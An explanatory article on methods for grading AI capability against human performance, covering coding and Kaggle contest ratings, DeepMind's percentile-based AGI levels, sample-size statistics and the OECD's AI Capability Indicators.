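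### How test conditions change the title

At the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi worked under the students' limit of 50 submissions per problem and scored 213, too low for a medal. Choosing its 50 submissions at random would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI later removed the limit, and with 10,000 submissions per problem the same system scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The second result shows that the system could generate a gold-medal set of answers but could not yet pick them out within 50 submissions.

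Researchers often allow AI systems several tries at a problem without penalty. ByteDance, in its *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), reports gold-medal results in five simulated contests of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of three university students compete. It counted a problem as solved if any of eight independent attempts succeeded. A real team gets a 20-minute penalty for each wrong submission on a problem it eventually solves. That penalty only separates teams that solved the same number of problems, so it would rarely change a medal by itself. Not having to choose which of the eight programs to submit is a bigger advantage.

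Computing power matters at least as much. Nvidia's IOI entry obeyed the students' rules on time, internet access and submissions, but it ran on up to 760 graphics processors and wrote as many as 1,000 programs for a problem in its last round. Ficek and colleagues state that the resources were not equal. An earlier general version of the system averaged 304 points on the 2025 IOI problems with a single attempt and 502 with five rounds of attempts and feedback. The gold threshold that year was 438.3, so on average the system needed more than a single attempt to reach gold. Luck also played some part in the 2026 result. Five later runs of the standard method on the same problems scored between 495.0 and 545.8, and the lowest would have lost to the best student by about three points.

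Time limits affect people and machines differently. A model can work on every problem at once, so OpenAI assumed typical human solving times when it calculated o3's rating of 2724. Using o3's actual speed on a very large cluster would have produced a higher rating. At the AtCoder finals, a shorter contest would have understated what OpenAI's system could do. After two hours it had solved three of the five problems, enough to win a two-hour contest, but it later solved the two hardest as well, one of which took about three hours.

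Models may also have seen the problems before. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 on three IOI tasks, from 2022, 2024 and 2025. Human contestants found the three about equally hard, with average scores between 36.84 and 38.45 out of 100, but GPT-5.5 averaged 67.04 on the oldest and 24.88 on the newest. All three tasks were published before its training data ended, but the older ones have had more time to collect solutions and discussion online, which may explain the pattern. Three tasks are too few to be sure, since the newest might be the kind of problem that suits the model least. Live contests avoid this uncertainty by using new problems.

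In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of method affects a model's rating. They tested five models on contests held between February and September 2025 and calculated ratings from the places the models would have taken. When a model had written both right and wrong programs, submitting the wrong ones first could lower its rating by up to 394 points. Running the same model again on the same contests changed its average rating by up to 349 points.

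The choice of contest made the largest difference. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2, which would make it a Candidate Master. It averaged only 948 in Division 4, which is meant for the weakest contestants, and scored 1098 and 909 in the two Division 1 contests, all of which are Newbie ratings. In Division 1, a rating can depend on a single problem. In one contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in the first run and none in another, and the two ratings were 1,348 points apart. The low Division 4 result is harder to explain, but one likely reason is that good contestants solve nearly every problem there, so penalties for failed attempts decide the order.

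The same problem has affected published figures. DeepSeek's first report on its R1 model gave it a rating of 2029, which is Candidate Master. A later report gave the same version 1530, which is Specialist, two ranks lower.

A single win is weaker evidence than a rating built on many contests. In December 2025 an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, using about $1,300 worth of calls to other companies' models. According to CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026), the agent had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests, and its estimated AtCoder rating would put it only 66th among active users. The norms for the upper chess titles guard against awarding a title for one unusually good result.

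### Kaggle medals

For data science, most researchers use MLE-bench, OpenAI's set of 75 past Kaggle competitions. The agent gets the original task and data and has 24 hours to train a model and submit predictions. Kaggle keeps its test answers private, so OpenAI split each competition's training data into a new training set and a new test set. The agent earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have earned that medal on the human leaderboard. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), an experienced engineer would need under two hours for 22 of the tasks, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15.

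*KAPSO* (January 2026) reports that an agent called Leeroo won medals in 68% of the easy competitions, 45% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones, or 38 of the 75 overall. The best open-source rival in the comparison won medals in 35% overall. Some of Leeroo's lead probably comes from its developers' rule of stopping a run as soon as the benchmark's own grader reported a medal. A person on Kaggle doesn't learn the final result until the competition closes, and may well spoil a winning entry by continuing to change it.

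Other results come from smaller or easier sets of tasks. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71%, which is six medals in seven competitions, all chosen from the 22 easy ones. Agents also differ in how much they practice before the test. ML-Master 2.0, the agent described in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026), first worked through 407 other Kaggle competitions. This isn't cheating, since people also prepare by entering competitions, but the resulting medals measure the agent together with its experience.

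Even gold medals vary in difficulty. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) gives the cut-offs for several competitions. Gold required finishing in the top 5 of 50 teams (10%) in a competition on detecting insults, but in the top 13 of 1,688 (0.8%) in one on predicting which chatbot answer people prefer. In some older competitions, agents also compete against rivals who had much worse tools. Entrants in a 2013 contest on recognising birdsong, for example, did not have the pretrained neural networks that an agent can download today.

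Winning gold in 7% of the 75 competitions would not make an agent a Kaggle Grandmaster, even though it would have the five golds needed. The agent could win them in a day by running all 75 competitions at once, while a person would need years of live competitions. The same number of medals is therefore much weaker evidence of skill for the agent.

### Above grandmaster

Chess, Codeforces and Kaggle all have a highest title, and machines have surpassed the best people in at least the first two. If FIDE added titles above its highest one in steps of 100 points, Magnus Carlsen's record rating of 2882 would earn the title that starts at 2800, and the best engine of 2020, rated 3558, would earn the one that starts at 3500. Seven of the new titles would lie above any rating a person has ever held, although the number could be smaller because the engine's rating comes from a separate pool. By the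 rating formula, the 2020 engine should score about 98% against Rybka, rated 2902, yet "superhuman" is the only name for both.

Go's ladder of ranks also ended too low to show how strong AI had become. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and the champion Ke Jie in 2017, and the Chinese Weiqi Association gave it the highest professional rank, 9 dan (*Learning to Play*). Many players AlphaGo could beat easily already held that rank.

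A number can continue where the names stop, but a rating worked out from contests with people also breaks down near the top. Zheng and colleagues find a system's rating r from its finishing place m with this equation:

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ) / 400))

The sum runs over the human contestants, whose ratings are rᵢ, and each term is the chance that one of them finishes ahead of the system. Suppose the system comes first, so m is 1, and every opponent has a rating of 1500. With 100 opponents, r is about 2300. With 1,000 opponents, it is about 2700. The system came first in both contests, so the extra 400 points come from the size of the field. OpenAI's method, which finds the most likely rating, has an even worse problem. If a system finishes first every time, a higher rating always fits the results better, so there is no finite best estimate. This is already a practical concern. *Step 3.5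 Flash* (2026), a paper by the developers of a language model, warns that leading models do so well in Division 2 contests that their ratings may be statistical outliers.

Contest scores also have a ceiling. An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, and another solved all five at AtCoder in 2026. Once a system has full marks, a better one can only beat it on speed. Organisers can set harder problems, but when no person can solve them, the human contestants all score zero and the ranking doesn't measure how far ahead the machine is.

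Heuristic contests don't have this ceiling, because an approximate answer can nearly always be improved. The organisers of the 2026 AtCoder finals picked a heuristic problem that they thought would favour people, but OpenAI's system still won easily. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that Dębiak, the previous year's winner, guessed people would need at least a few more days of work to match its score, though he stressed how hard this was to predict. An estimate like his measures the AI's lead in human working time, which could in principle keep growing after an AI has earned the highest title. The measure only works if people could reach the AI's score with more time, so it may not work at all in chess, where a weaker player doesn't catch up by thinking for another week.

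## Levels defined by percentile of human performance

Most kinds of work have no contests that could produce a rating. Testers can more easily give people and AI systems the same test, then grade each system by the share of people it outperforms. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known scale of this kind in 2023 and revised it in September 2025. The table lists each level with some of the narrow systems they place there.

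| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs, such as SHRDLU from 1971 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson, and the best language models of 2023 at short essays and simple coding |
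| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, and the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), AlphaZero, Stockfish |

Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in the first version, and older discussions of the scale use that name. The same levels apply to general systems, which must reach a level's percentile on most cognitive tasks.

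The comparison group changes across the scale. A calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic but stays at Level 0 because it contains no AI. Level 1 compares a system with an unskilled person, Levels 2 to 4 compare it with skilled adults, and Level 5 compares it with everybody. This makes Level 1 very wide. It includes both a chess program that barely beats someone who learned the rules this morning and one that beats 49% of tournament players.

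The steps between levels differ in size. If skill follows a bell curve, Competent (50th percentile) is the average, Expert (90th) is 1.28 standard deviations above it, and Exceptional (99th) is 2.33 above. The step from Competent to Expert is therefore slightly bigger than the step from Expert to Exceptional. The last step has no fixed size because it depends on how good the best person in the world is.

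Morris and colleagues call their assignment of systems to levels approximate. They put Deep Blue and AlphaGo at Level 4, although both beat world-class champions, and put AlphaZero and Stockfish at Level 5. They don't explain the difference, but it may be because Deep Blue and AlphaGo each lost a game in their most famous matches.

### The six principles

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions of AGI, including the Turing test and the one in OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them.

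1. Judge what a system can do, whatever process it uses. Consciousness and humanlike thinking have no bearing on its level.
2. Measure both performance and generality.
3. Test cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical abilities add to a system's generality, but AGI does not require them.
4. Grade potential. A system that can do a job has reached the level even if laws or public unease keep anyone from using it.
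5. Choose realistic tasks that people value, even if they are harder to score than standard tests.
6. Define stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finish line, as the car industry does with its levels of driving automation.

Grading a system by its potential can conflict with choosing realistic tasks, as with DALL-E 2. Morris and colleagues rate it Expert but add that it may only be Competent in practice, because most users can't write the instructions needed to get its best pictures. Some users bought better instructions from specialists.

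### Placing a system on the scale

Morris and colleagues proposed no test, so anyone who wants to use their levels has to build one. Three of them, including the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, later worked on *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which gives a more detailed procedure for testing a system, collecting human scores on the same tasks and finding where the system's score falls among them.

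Suppose a law firm wants to grade a system that translates Spanish contracts into English. It first has to define the task, as precisely as it can, because a system could be good at translating contracts and poor at translating poetry. It then chooses the reference population, which might be professional legal translators or all bilingual adults. The firm should choose before it sees any scores, so that it can't pick whichever group makes the system look best.

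The test should use unpublished contracts, so that they can't have been in the system's training data. Burnell and colleagues also want an independent party to audit the tasks and the results. They recommend a mix of formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

The translators then take the test under the same conditions as the system, with the same instructions and tools. Deciding which tools to allow is hard. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching instead of memory. Taking tools away from people can be just as misleading. Morris and colleagues suggest that it may be useful to compare a self-driving car with a person using modern driver-assistance features, since the car would replace that kind of driver.

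If 200 translators take the test and the system scores higher than 184 of them, it has beaten 92% and is rated Expert. But a different 200 translators would have given a somewhat different figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 87% to 95%, so the system might only be Competent. Narrowing the interval to two points either side of 92% would take about 700 translators.

That range accounts only for chance in who took part. Burnell and colleagues list three more sources of uncertainty: badly written or repetitive tasks, tests that measure something other than the intended ability, and the randomness of AI systems, which can give very different answers to the same question. Because of this randomness, the firm should also run the system several times.

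Professional exams come closest to this procedure, because their organisers already have human scores. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) tested two OpenAI models on an exam that plastic surgeons take during their training. GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly, which put it at the 3rd percentile of 1,255 trainees. GPT-4 answered 78% correctly and reached the 97th percentile. These percentiles correspond to Emerging and Expert on the scale of Morris and colleagues.

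The jump looks so large because the trainees' scores were close together, and when scores are close, a small difference in score makes a large difference in percentile. If the scores followed a bell curve, these two results imply a median of about 65% and a standard deviation of about 7 points. Expert would then begin at about 74% and Exceptional at about 81%, so three more correct answers in every hundred would have moved GPT-4 up another level. The percentiles are also limited by the exam, which tests what a trainee surgeon knows and can't show whether anyone can operate.

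Some exams are too easy to separate the people at the top. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes AP Biology, an exam for American high-school students marked from 1 to 5. GPT-4 got a 5 but reached only the 85th percentile, because 15% of students also get a 5. Nobody can qualify as an Expert through this exam, however good they are at biology.

### Grandmasters among other chess players

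Chess shows clearly how much the reference population matters, because FIDE's lists cover most people who play seriously. In October 2023, 17,047 players held one of the four open titles, and 1,813 of them were Grandmasters. If titles rank players correctly by strength, the weakest Grandmaster was stronger than the 15,234 players with lower titles, or 89.4% of the group. With titled players as the reference population, that Grandmaster would be rated Competent, just short of Expert.

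By May 2026 there were 1,889 Grandmasters among 19,464 titled players, so the weakest Grandmaster ranked above 90.3% of the group, which is Expert level. The Grandmaster reached that level without playing any better, because the group had grown by about 2,400 players, of whom only 76 were Grandmasters.

Both counts include people who have stopped playing. chessstats.app's *Top Standard Chess Players*, which uses FIDE data, lists 1,309 Grandmasters among 11,145 active title holders in June 2026. The weakest Grandmaster is therefore above 88.3% of them, which puts that player back at Competent.

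The result changes much more if the reference population includes players without titles. The site chessstats.app counted 297,286 active players with a standard (slow-game) rating.

| Title | Active holders | Weakest holder outperforms, among titled players | Weakest holder outperforms, among all rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 1,309 | 88.3% (Competent) | 99.6% (Exceptional) |
| International Master | 2,451 | 66.3% (Competent) | 98.7% (Expert) |
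| FIDE Master | 5,012 | 21.3% (Emerging) | 97.0% (Expert) |
| Candidate Master | 2,373 | 0% (Emerging) | 96.3% (Expert) |

The percentages in the last column are slightly too high because some untitled players are stronger than some Candidate Masters. Even so, a Candidate Master is at the bottom of the scale if "skilled" means having a title, and two levels higher if it means having a rating.

The top 1% of active players is about 2,970 people. Grandmasters and International Masters together number 3,760, so Level 4 begins among the International Masters and extends up to Magnus Carlsen, who was rated 2841.

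Counting more players makes little difference to Grandmasters' percentile. Friedel (2025), in *Chess Statistics Today*, counts 502,209 people on FIDE's full list for slow games and 1,643,067 when the lists for faster games are included. There were fewer than 1,900 Grandmasters at the time, so the weakest stood above 99.6% of the first group and 99.9% of the second. Counting only adults, as the scale specifies, also makes little difference. About 41% of the active players whose ages chessstats.app lists are under 20, and removing that share of the population would still leave the weakest Grandmaster above 99%.

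Which country the players come from can matter a great deal, though. Friedel reports that China has only about 658 active rated players, because most Chinese people who like board games play xiangqi instead of chess. Yet the average rating of China's ten best players is the third highest in the world. The top 1% of Chinese players is six or seven people, all of them strong Grandmasters. India has about 32,500 rated players, so its top 1% is 325 people, but it has fewer than 90 Grandmasters. A program at the 99th percentile of Chinese players would be much stronger than one at the 99th percentile of Indian players.

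### Who counts as a skilled adult

Morris and colleagues define skilled adults as adults who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means everyone who is literate and fluent in English. This sets a low bar, because an Expert writer only has to be better than nine out of ten fluent adults, and most people who write for a living probably are. An editor hiring a columnist would want to compare candidates with other columnists. Fulbright (2022), in *The Expertise Level*, quotes the psychologist Fernand Gobet's definition of an expert as someone who gets results "vastly superior to those obtained by the majority of the population", but this definition doesn't specify which population to use.

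"Levels of AGI" doesn't always apply its own definition. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because the program makes better pictures than most people can draw. But most people can't draw well, and the definition requires a comparison with people who can. A program that beats 90% of the general public at illustration might not beat half of all illustrators.

The best-known dispute over a reference population concerns the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated exam, around the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced that figure to people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Most February test-takers have already failed the exam in July, and they tend to score lower than first-time takers.

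*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on training a small model to answer bar exam questions, reports the corrected figures. GPT-4 scored at the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July and the 62nd percentile of all first-time takers. On the written part alone, it scored at the 48th and 42nd percentiles against the same groups. So the same answers can place GPT-4 at the Expert, Competent or Emerging level. The written scores are less reliable because the original evaluation didn't use the standard grading guidelines and reported only GPT-4's best results.

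In the New York State Bar Association article *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez says that anyone comparing GPT-4 with actual lawyers should look only at people who pass the exam, rather than all first-time takers. That would lower its percentile again. GPT-4 beat 62 of every 100 first-time takers. If 25 of those 100 failed and GPT-4 outscored all of them, it beat 37 of the 75 who passed, or 49%, just below the Competent level.

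The right human population for comparison depends on the purpose. A client deciding whether to trust a machine's legal advice needs a comparison with practising lawyers, while a law school checking whether its exam still tests anything would want a comparison with its own students.

Researchers who grade general ability also disagree about which people to compare models with. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. These scores measure how much of such an adult's ability a model has, so GPT-5's score doesn't mean that it outperforms 57% of people.

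Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to compare AI with the whole population of the world. Their scale sets the level of a task by the share of people who would succeed at it:

L = −log_B(p)

Here L is the level, p is the share of the world's people who could do the task, and B is a base that the researchers estimate separately for each ability. If B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do is at level 2. Each level is ten times as rare as the one before, so this scale distinguishes many more levels of rare ability than a percentile scale, whose last threshold for skilled adults is the 99th percentile. If only the world's 1,889 Grandmasters could play chess as well as a Grandmaster, they would be about one person in four million, which is level 6.6.

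Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate p with a language model. They start with results from tests such as PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds' schoolwork. For each question, they tell the model who took the test and how many got it right, then ask it to predict how many people worldwide would. To check the method, they used a subgroup's results to predict the results of everyone who took the same test, and the best version made only small errors. But this check can only cover people who took a test. The method is needed for people who have never taken one, and nobody yet knows how large its errors are for them.

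### Collecting enough human scores

Most AI tests have no human scores, and the scores that exist often come from a small, easily recruited group, such as the researchers' students and colleagues. Romero and colleagues cite a review that found other problems, including that people and models answered different sets of questions and that researchers did not report uncertainty.

Many human baselines are also just averages. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Romero and colleagues report that human experts average about 70%, while leading models score 85% to 88%. The models beat the average expert, but we can't find their percentile without every expert's score, or at least the spread of scores. A model scoring 85% would beat practically every expert if nearly all of them scored between 65% and 75%, but many fewer if their scores ranged from 40% to 100%.

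*PICon* (2026), a method for checking whether chatbots that play a character stay consistent, shows how researchers assemble a typical baseline. The researchers recruited 63 people by asking participants to bring in others, so most of the group were in their twenties to forties and many were Korean. They stopped when new recruits no longer changed the results much, which they checked by comparing the group after each round of recruitment with the group before it. These groups overlap heavily (53 of the 63 people were in both in the last comparison), which makes a difference hard to detect.

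Sixty-three people may be enough to estimate an average, but they are too few to establish a high percentile, because each person counts for 1.6 percentage points. Even if the 63 had been chosen at random, the chance that they included anyone above the 99th percentile of the population would be less than half.

A tester needs a random sample of about 300 people to be 95% sure of including even one person from the top 1%. The chance that a random person is below the 99th percentile is 0.99, so the chance that all n people in a sample are below it is 0.99 to the power of n, which falls to 5% when n is 299. Finding out where the top 1% begins takes many more people. In a sample of 1,000, about ten people should be above the 99th percentile, but by chance the number could easily be as low as four or as high as sixteen.

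The same calculation shows why a sample can't prove that a system is Superhuman. Suppose a system beats all 299 people in a random sample. If 1% of the population could beat it, this would happen only 5% of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% could, which supports a grade of Exceptional. Showing that fewer than one person in 10,000 could beat the system would take a sample of about 30,000 people, and even that wouldn't prove that nobody could. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

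Testers can avoid this problem when they know who the best people are. Chess and Codeforces have public rankings, so a developer can find the top players and challenge them. Nobody publishes a ranking of the world's contract translators. The top grade is therefore easiest to award in games and contests and much harder to award in ordinary work, where it would matter more.

Some testers are beginning to report more about their human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, requires developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. It also recommends calculating the necessary sample size in advance. Experts in these fields are scarce and expensive, so most developers will probably recruit far fewer than 300, and claims about the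 99th percentile of such experts deserve suspicion.

### Grades relative to particular people

Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, use a scale that doesn't require choosing a population. They grade a system against particular people, usually its operators. The examples in the table are mostly from chess.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
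| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that the people can't do | Chess programs of 1966 against a master |
| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, but sometimes finds a surprising move | Chess programs of 1986 against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some games and loses others | A home computer of 1991 against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally strong people | The best chess programs just before 1996 |
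| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs of 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice can no longer improve its play | Chess programs from about 2016 |
| Optimal | Plays perfectly | Checkers programs from 2007 |

A system's grade depends on whom it faces, so one chess program can be superhuman against its owner and infrahuman against a Grandmaster. Grading a system against its owner helps in judging whether the owner can control it. An infrahuman system can still surprise the owner with a clever tactic, and a superhuman one will win any contest between them. Whether the system also beats 90% of other people doesn't affect the owner's ability to control it.

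The two scales use "superhuman" differently. A chess program rated 2900 would be above Carlsen, at 2841, and therefore above every living player, so Morris and colleagues would call it Superhuman. But by the rating formula it would score only 58% against Carlsen, which makes it par-human against him on the other scale. Chess programs had to improve much more before they could expect to win every time.

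Unlike the percentile scale, the relative scale also has grades for systems that are already better than everyone. Testers can check whether a program is efficient by letting a strong player overrule it and comparing the results with those of the program alone. In chess, teams of a person and a program used to beat programs playing alone, but by about 2016 they were starting to lose that advantage. A program can be superhuman without being efficient, because it may beat every master and still occasionally make a move that a master can see is wrong.

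Optimal is the only grade that doesn't depend on human performance, since it compares a system with the best possible play. A system can be optimal without being superhuman. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example, so a perfect program can only draw with them. Checkers has a known perfect strategy, but the level of perfect play in chess is still only estimated. Few tasks outside games have a known best result. No one can say what a perfect legal brief would look like, so graders have to compare a brief with other people's briefs or with a written description of a good one.

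## Levels defined by written descriptions of ability

A descriptor scale defines each level with a written description of ability. Language schools use one, the common European scale, to grade learners. A learner at A1, the lowest level, can introduce themselves and ask where someone lives, while a learner at C2 can understand practically anything they hear or read.

### The OECD's nine scales

The most detailed scales of this kind for AI are the AI Capability Indicators, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) released in beta in June 2025. There are nine scales, each covering one broad human ability and divided into five levels.

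The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales over about five years. They looked for features that make a task harder for AI, and for evidence of what systems could already do, such as formal tests, competitions and studies of individual systems. Where they found too little evidence, they relied on their own judgement. Another 25 researchers reviewed the drafts in late 2024.

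Researchers have tested language and vision systems for decades but have hardly any formal tests of social interaction or creativity. The OECD could still grade AI on those two abilities, but it based the grades largely on opinion.

Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as finding web pages in Google Search. A level 5 system reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The table gives the ratings from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* for the best systems of November 2024.

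| Scale | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, and Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning programs that reason by explicit rules |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
| Vision | 3 | The best image-recognition systems |
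| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factory settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and factory automation |

The nine ratings form a capability profile, a set of separate grades with no total. The profile describes the whole field, because no single system earned all nine ratings. ChatGPT's grades were lower than the field's on some scales. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1 for problem solving, below the planning programs.

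A system can perform well and still get a low level. The planning programs organise deliveries better than people do, which would make them Superhuman narrow systems on the percentile scale of Morris and colleagues. But the OECD gives them level 2 because someone must first state the problem for them in technical terms.

The fact that every rating is 2 or 3 also means little. The OECD calls this an indirect consequence of how its experts built the scales. They put what AI had already achieved at the bottom and what it still lacked at the top, so the systems of the time were bound to land near the middle.

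### The language scale, level by level

The language scale covers six things: how well a system handles meaning, whether it works with text, speech and other formats, how many languages it knows, what knowledge it can draw on, how well it reasons, and how it learns. To see how the levels differ, suppose a passenger writes to a railway company, "Lovely, another delay. Just what I needed today."

A level 1 system matches keywords. It might find "delay" and return a page about refunds, or find "lovely" and classify the message as praise. It reads only text, in one language, and follows rules that people wrote. Keyword-based web search is the typical task.

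At level 2, a system writes grammatical sentences, draws its knowledge from a single collection of texts, and solves basic problems. It handles two formats in the languages with the most available data. It could send a polite, well-formed reply, but it might mistake the passenger's message for praise. The OECD places Apple's Siri at the low end of this level.

A level 3 system reliably interprets the meaning of a text correctly, so it should recognise a complaint, for example. It draws on many collections of texts, shows some logical and social reasoning, and works in most formats and a variety of languages. Its developers improve it by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further. Typical tasks are scoring essays and sorting texts into categories.

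A level 4 system also interprets the message in context, for example by noticing that the same passenger complained yesterday. It has knowledge on the scale of the whole web and handles all formats and many languages, including some with little written material. It learns continuously, so a major new version doesn't require a significant redesign. Its typical task is dialogue.

At level 5, a system understands style, tone and humour, and combines them with critical thinking and up-to-date knowledge. For example, it could reply to a joke about a late train with another joke, after checking whether the train was really late. It can pick up any language from a small amount of data and never stops learning.

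The OECD placed the language models of 2024 at the threshold between levels 2 and 3. The models had many level 3 abilities, but the experts judged that the models could not carry out well-formed analytical reasoning, tended to "hallucinate" (present false information as fact), and could not learn dynamically. The OECD gave them level 3 because they had most of the other abilities.

The objection about dynamic learning is odd, because the level 3 description doesn't require it. Continuous learning only appears at level 4. The wording of level 3 also varies. The OECD's full description requires "some forms of problem solving, logic and social reasoning", while the short version in its overview table refers to advanced logical and social reasoning. A judge who had only the short version would apply a stricter standard. A judge who relied on the typical tasks might have chosen level 4, since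 ChatGPT is best known for dialogue.

### Reliability and systems between two levels

The OECD says a system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of the ability described at a level to earn that level. This is stricter than many AI tests. Under this rule, o3 should get little credit for the programming problem it solved, because nearly all its attempts failed.

The OECD's vision experts examined 120 applications, chosen from a database of more than 600 because they worked fairly robustly. Half were at level 2, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. AI's rating on the vision scale is still 3, because the experts did not consider the level 4 performance dependable enough.

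The published rule doesn't give a success rate that counts as reliable. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step job without a mistake about 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will do so about 90% of the time. A few trials aren't enough to distinguish these systems. One that fails one time in ten has a 28% chance of passing twelve trials in a row. To be 95% sure that a system succeeds at least 95% of the time, a tester would need 59 successes without a failure.

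The word "most" also affects a system's level. The OECD's chapter on method states a different rule, under which AI at a given level can reproduce *all* aspects of the ability up to that level, although any particular system may lack some of them. Suppose judges grade a system separately on the six parts of the language scale, and it gets 4 for meaning, formats and languages, 3 for knowledge and learning, and 2 for reasoning. If "most" means at least four of the six, the system is at level 3, since five of its grades are 3 or higher. If all six must reach the level, it is at level 2. If its knowledge grade then improves to 4, the "most" rule moves it to level 4, even though its reasoning is still at level 2.

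Mixed cases like this are common. GPT-4o and the robot dog AIBO are both at level 2 for social interaction, but GPT-4o has a strong social memory and no body or sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. On problem solving, the OECD puts language models at level 3 for communication and level 1 for the kinds of problems they can handle. Averaging the two would give level 2, the same as the planning programs, which have nearly the opposite strengths.

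The order of the levels is sometimes doubtful. The OECD places AlphaZero at level 3 for creativity because its strategies surprised people. One of the examples at level 4 is a funny, personal wedding speech, which AlphaZero cannot write. GPT-4o could write a passable one, but the OECD considers language models typical of level 2 because their work seldom differs much from what people have already written.

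### Disagreement between judges

The OECD's ratings are not always consistent. One chapter puts models such as GPT-4 at "levels 2-3" for metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, while the overview puts them at level 2. The experts also had different expectations of future systems. On the knowledge scale, hallucination goes away only at level 5, but on the metacognition scale, systems can critically evaluate what they know from level 3. The OECD says it may need to harmonise the scales on this point, and accepts that many researchers may disagree with its ratings.

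Anyone can measure how much judges disagree by having them grade the same systems separately. The raw share of matching grades is misleading, though, because judges sometimes agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of systems on which two judges agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose the judges agree on 70 of 100 systems. If each judge gives half the systems level 2 and the other half level 3, they would agree on half by chance, so κ is 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4. If they spread their grades evenly over all five levels, chance agreement drops to 20% and κ rises to about 0.63. Grades that cluster at levels 2 and 3, as the OECD's do, therefore need more agreement to reach the same κ.

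The vision experts did compare judgements on 32 component skills from their own reading of the research, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers. The comparison is useful, but ChatGPT's answers aren't fully independent, since its knowledge of computer vision comes largely from what researchers have written.

Examples can help judges agree, but only if they fit the description. At level 5 of the metacognition scale, a system manages long-term tasks and decides when to delegate or abandon them. The example is an assistant that must find a file whose name has something to do with an eclipse and email it to Jason, which many of today's software agents could do. The level 3 example, a robot that works out how to open a door with an unfamiliar handle, sounds harder. A judge who relies on the examples will give different grades from one who relies on the descriptions.

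Written descriptions can still depend on which people a system is compared with. On the creativity scale, level 4 mirrors "the creativity of the general population" and level 5 is on a par with world-class creators. Level 5 of the vision scale is simply human vision. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, and plans to make this more consistent.

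### How the ratings have aged

The ratings were already out of date when they were published. OpenAI announced o3 a month after the experts' cut-off date, and the OECD left it and other advanced reasoning models for the next edition. That edition was planned for early 2026 but doesn't seem to have appeared. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026), a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe dated 8 September, still describes the indicators as a beta version.

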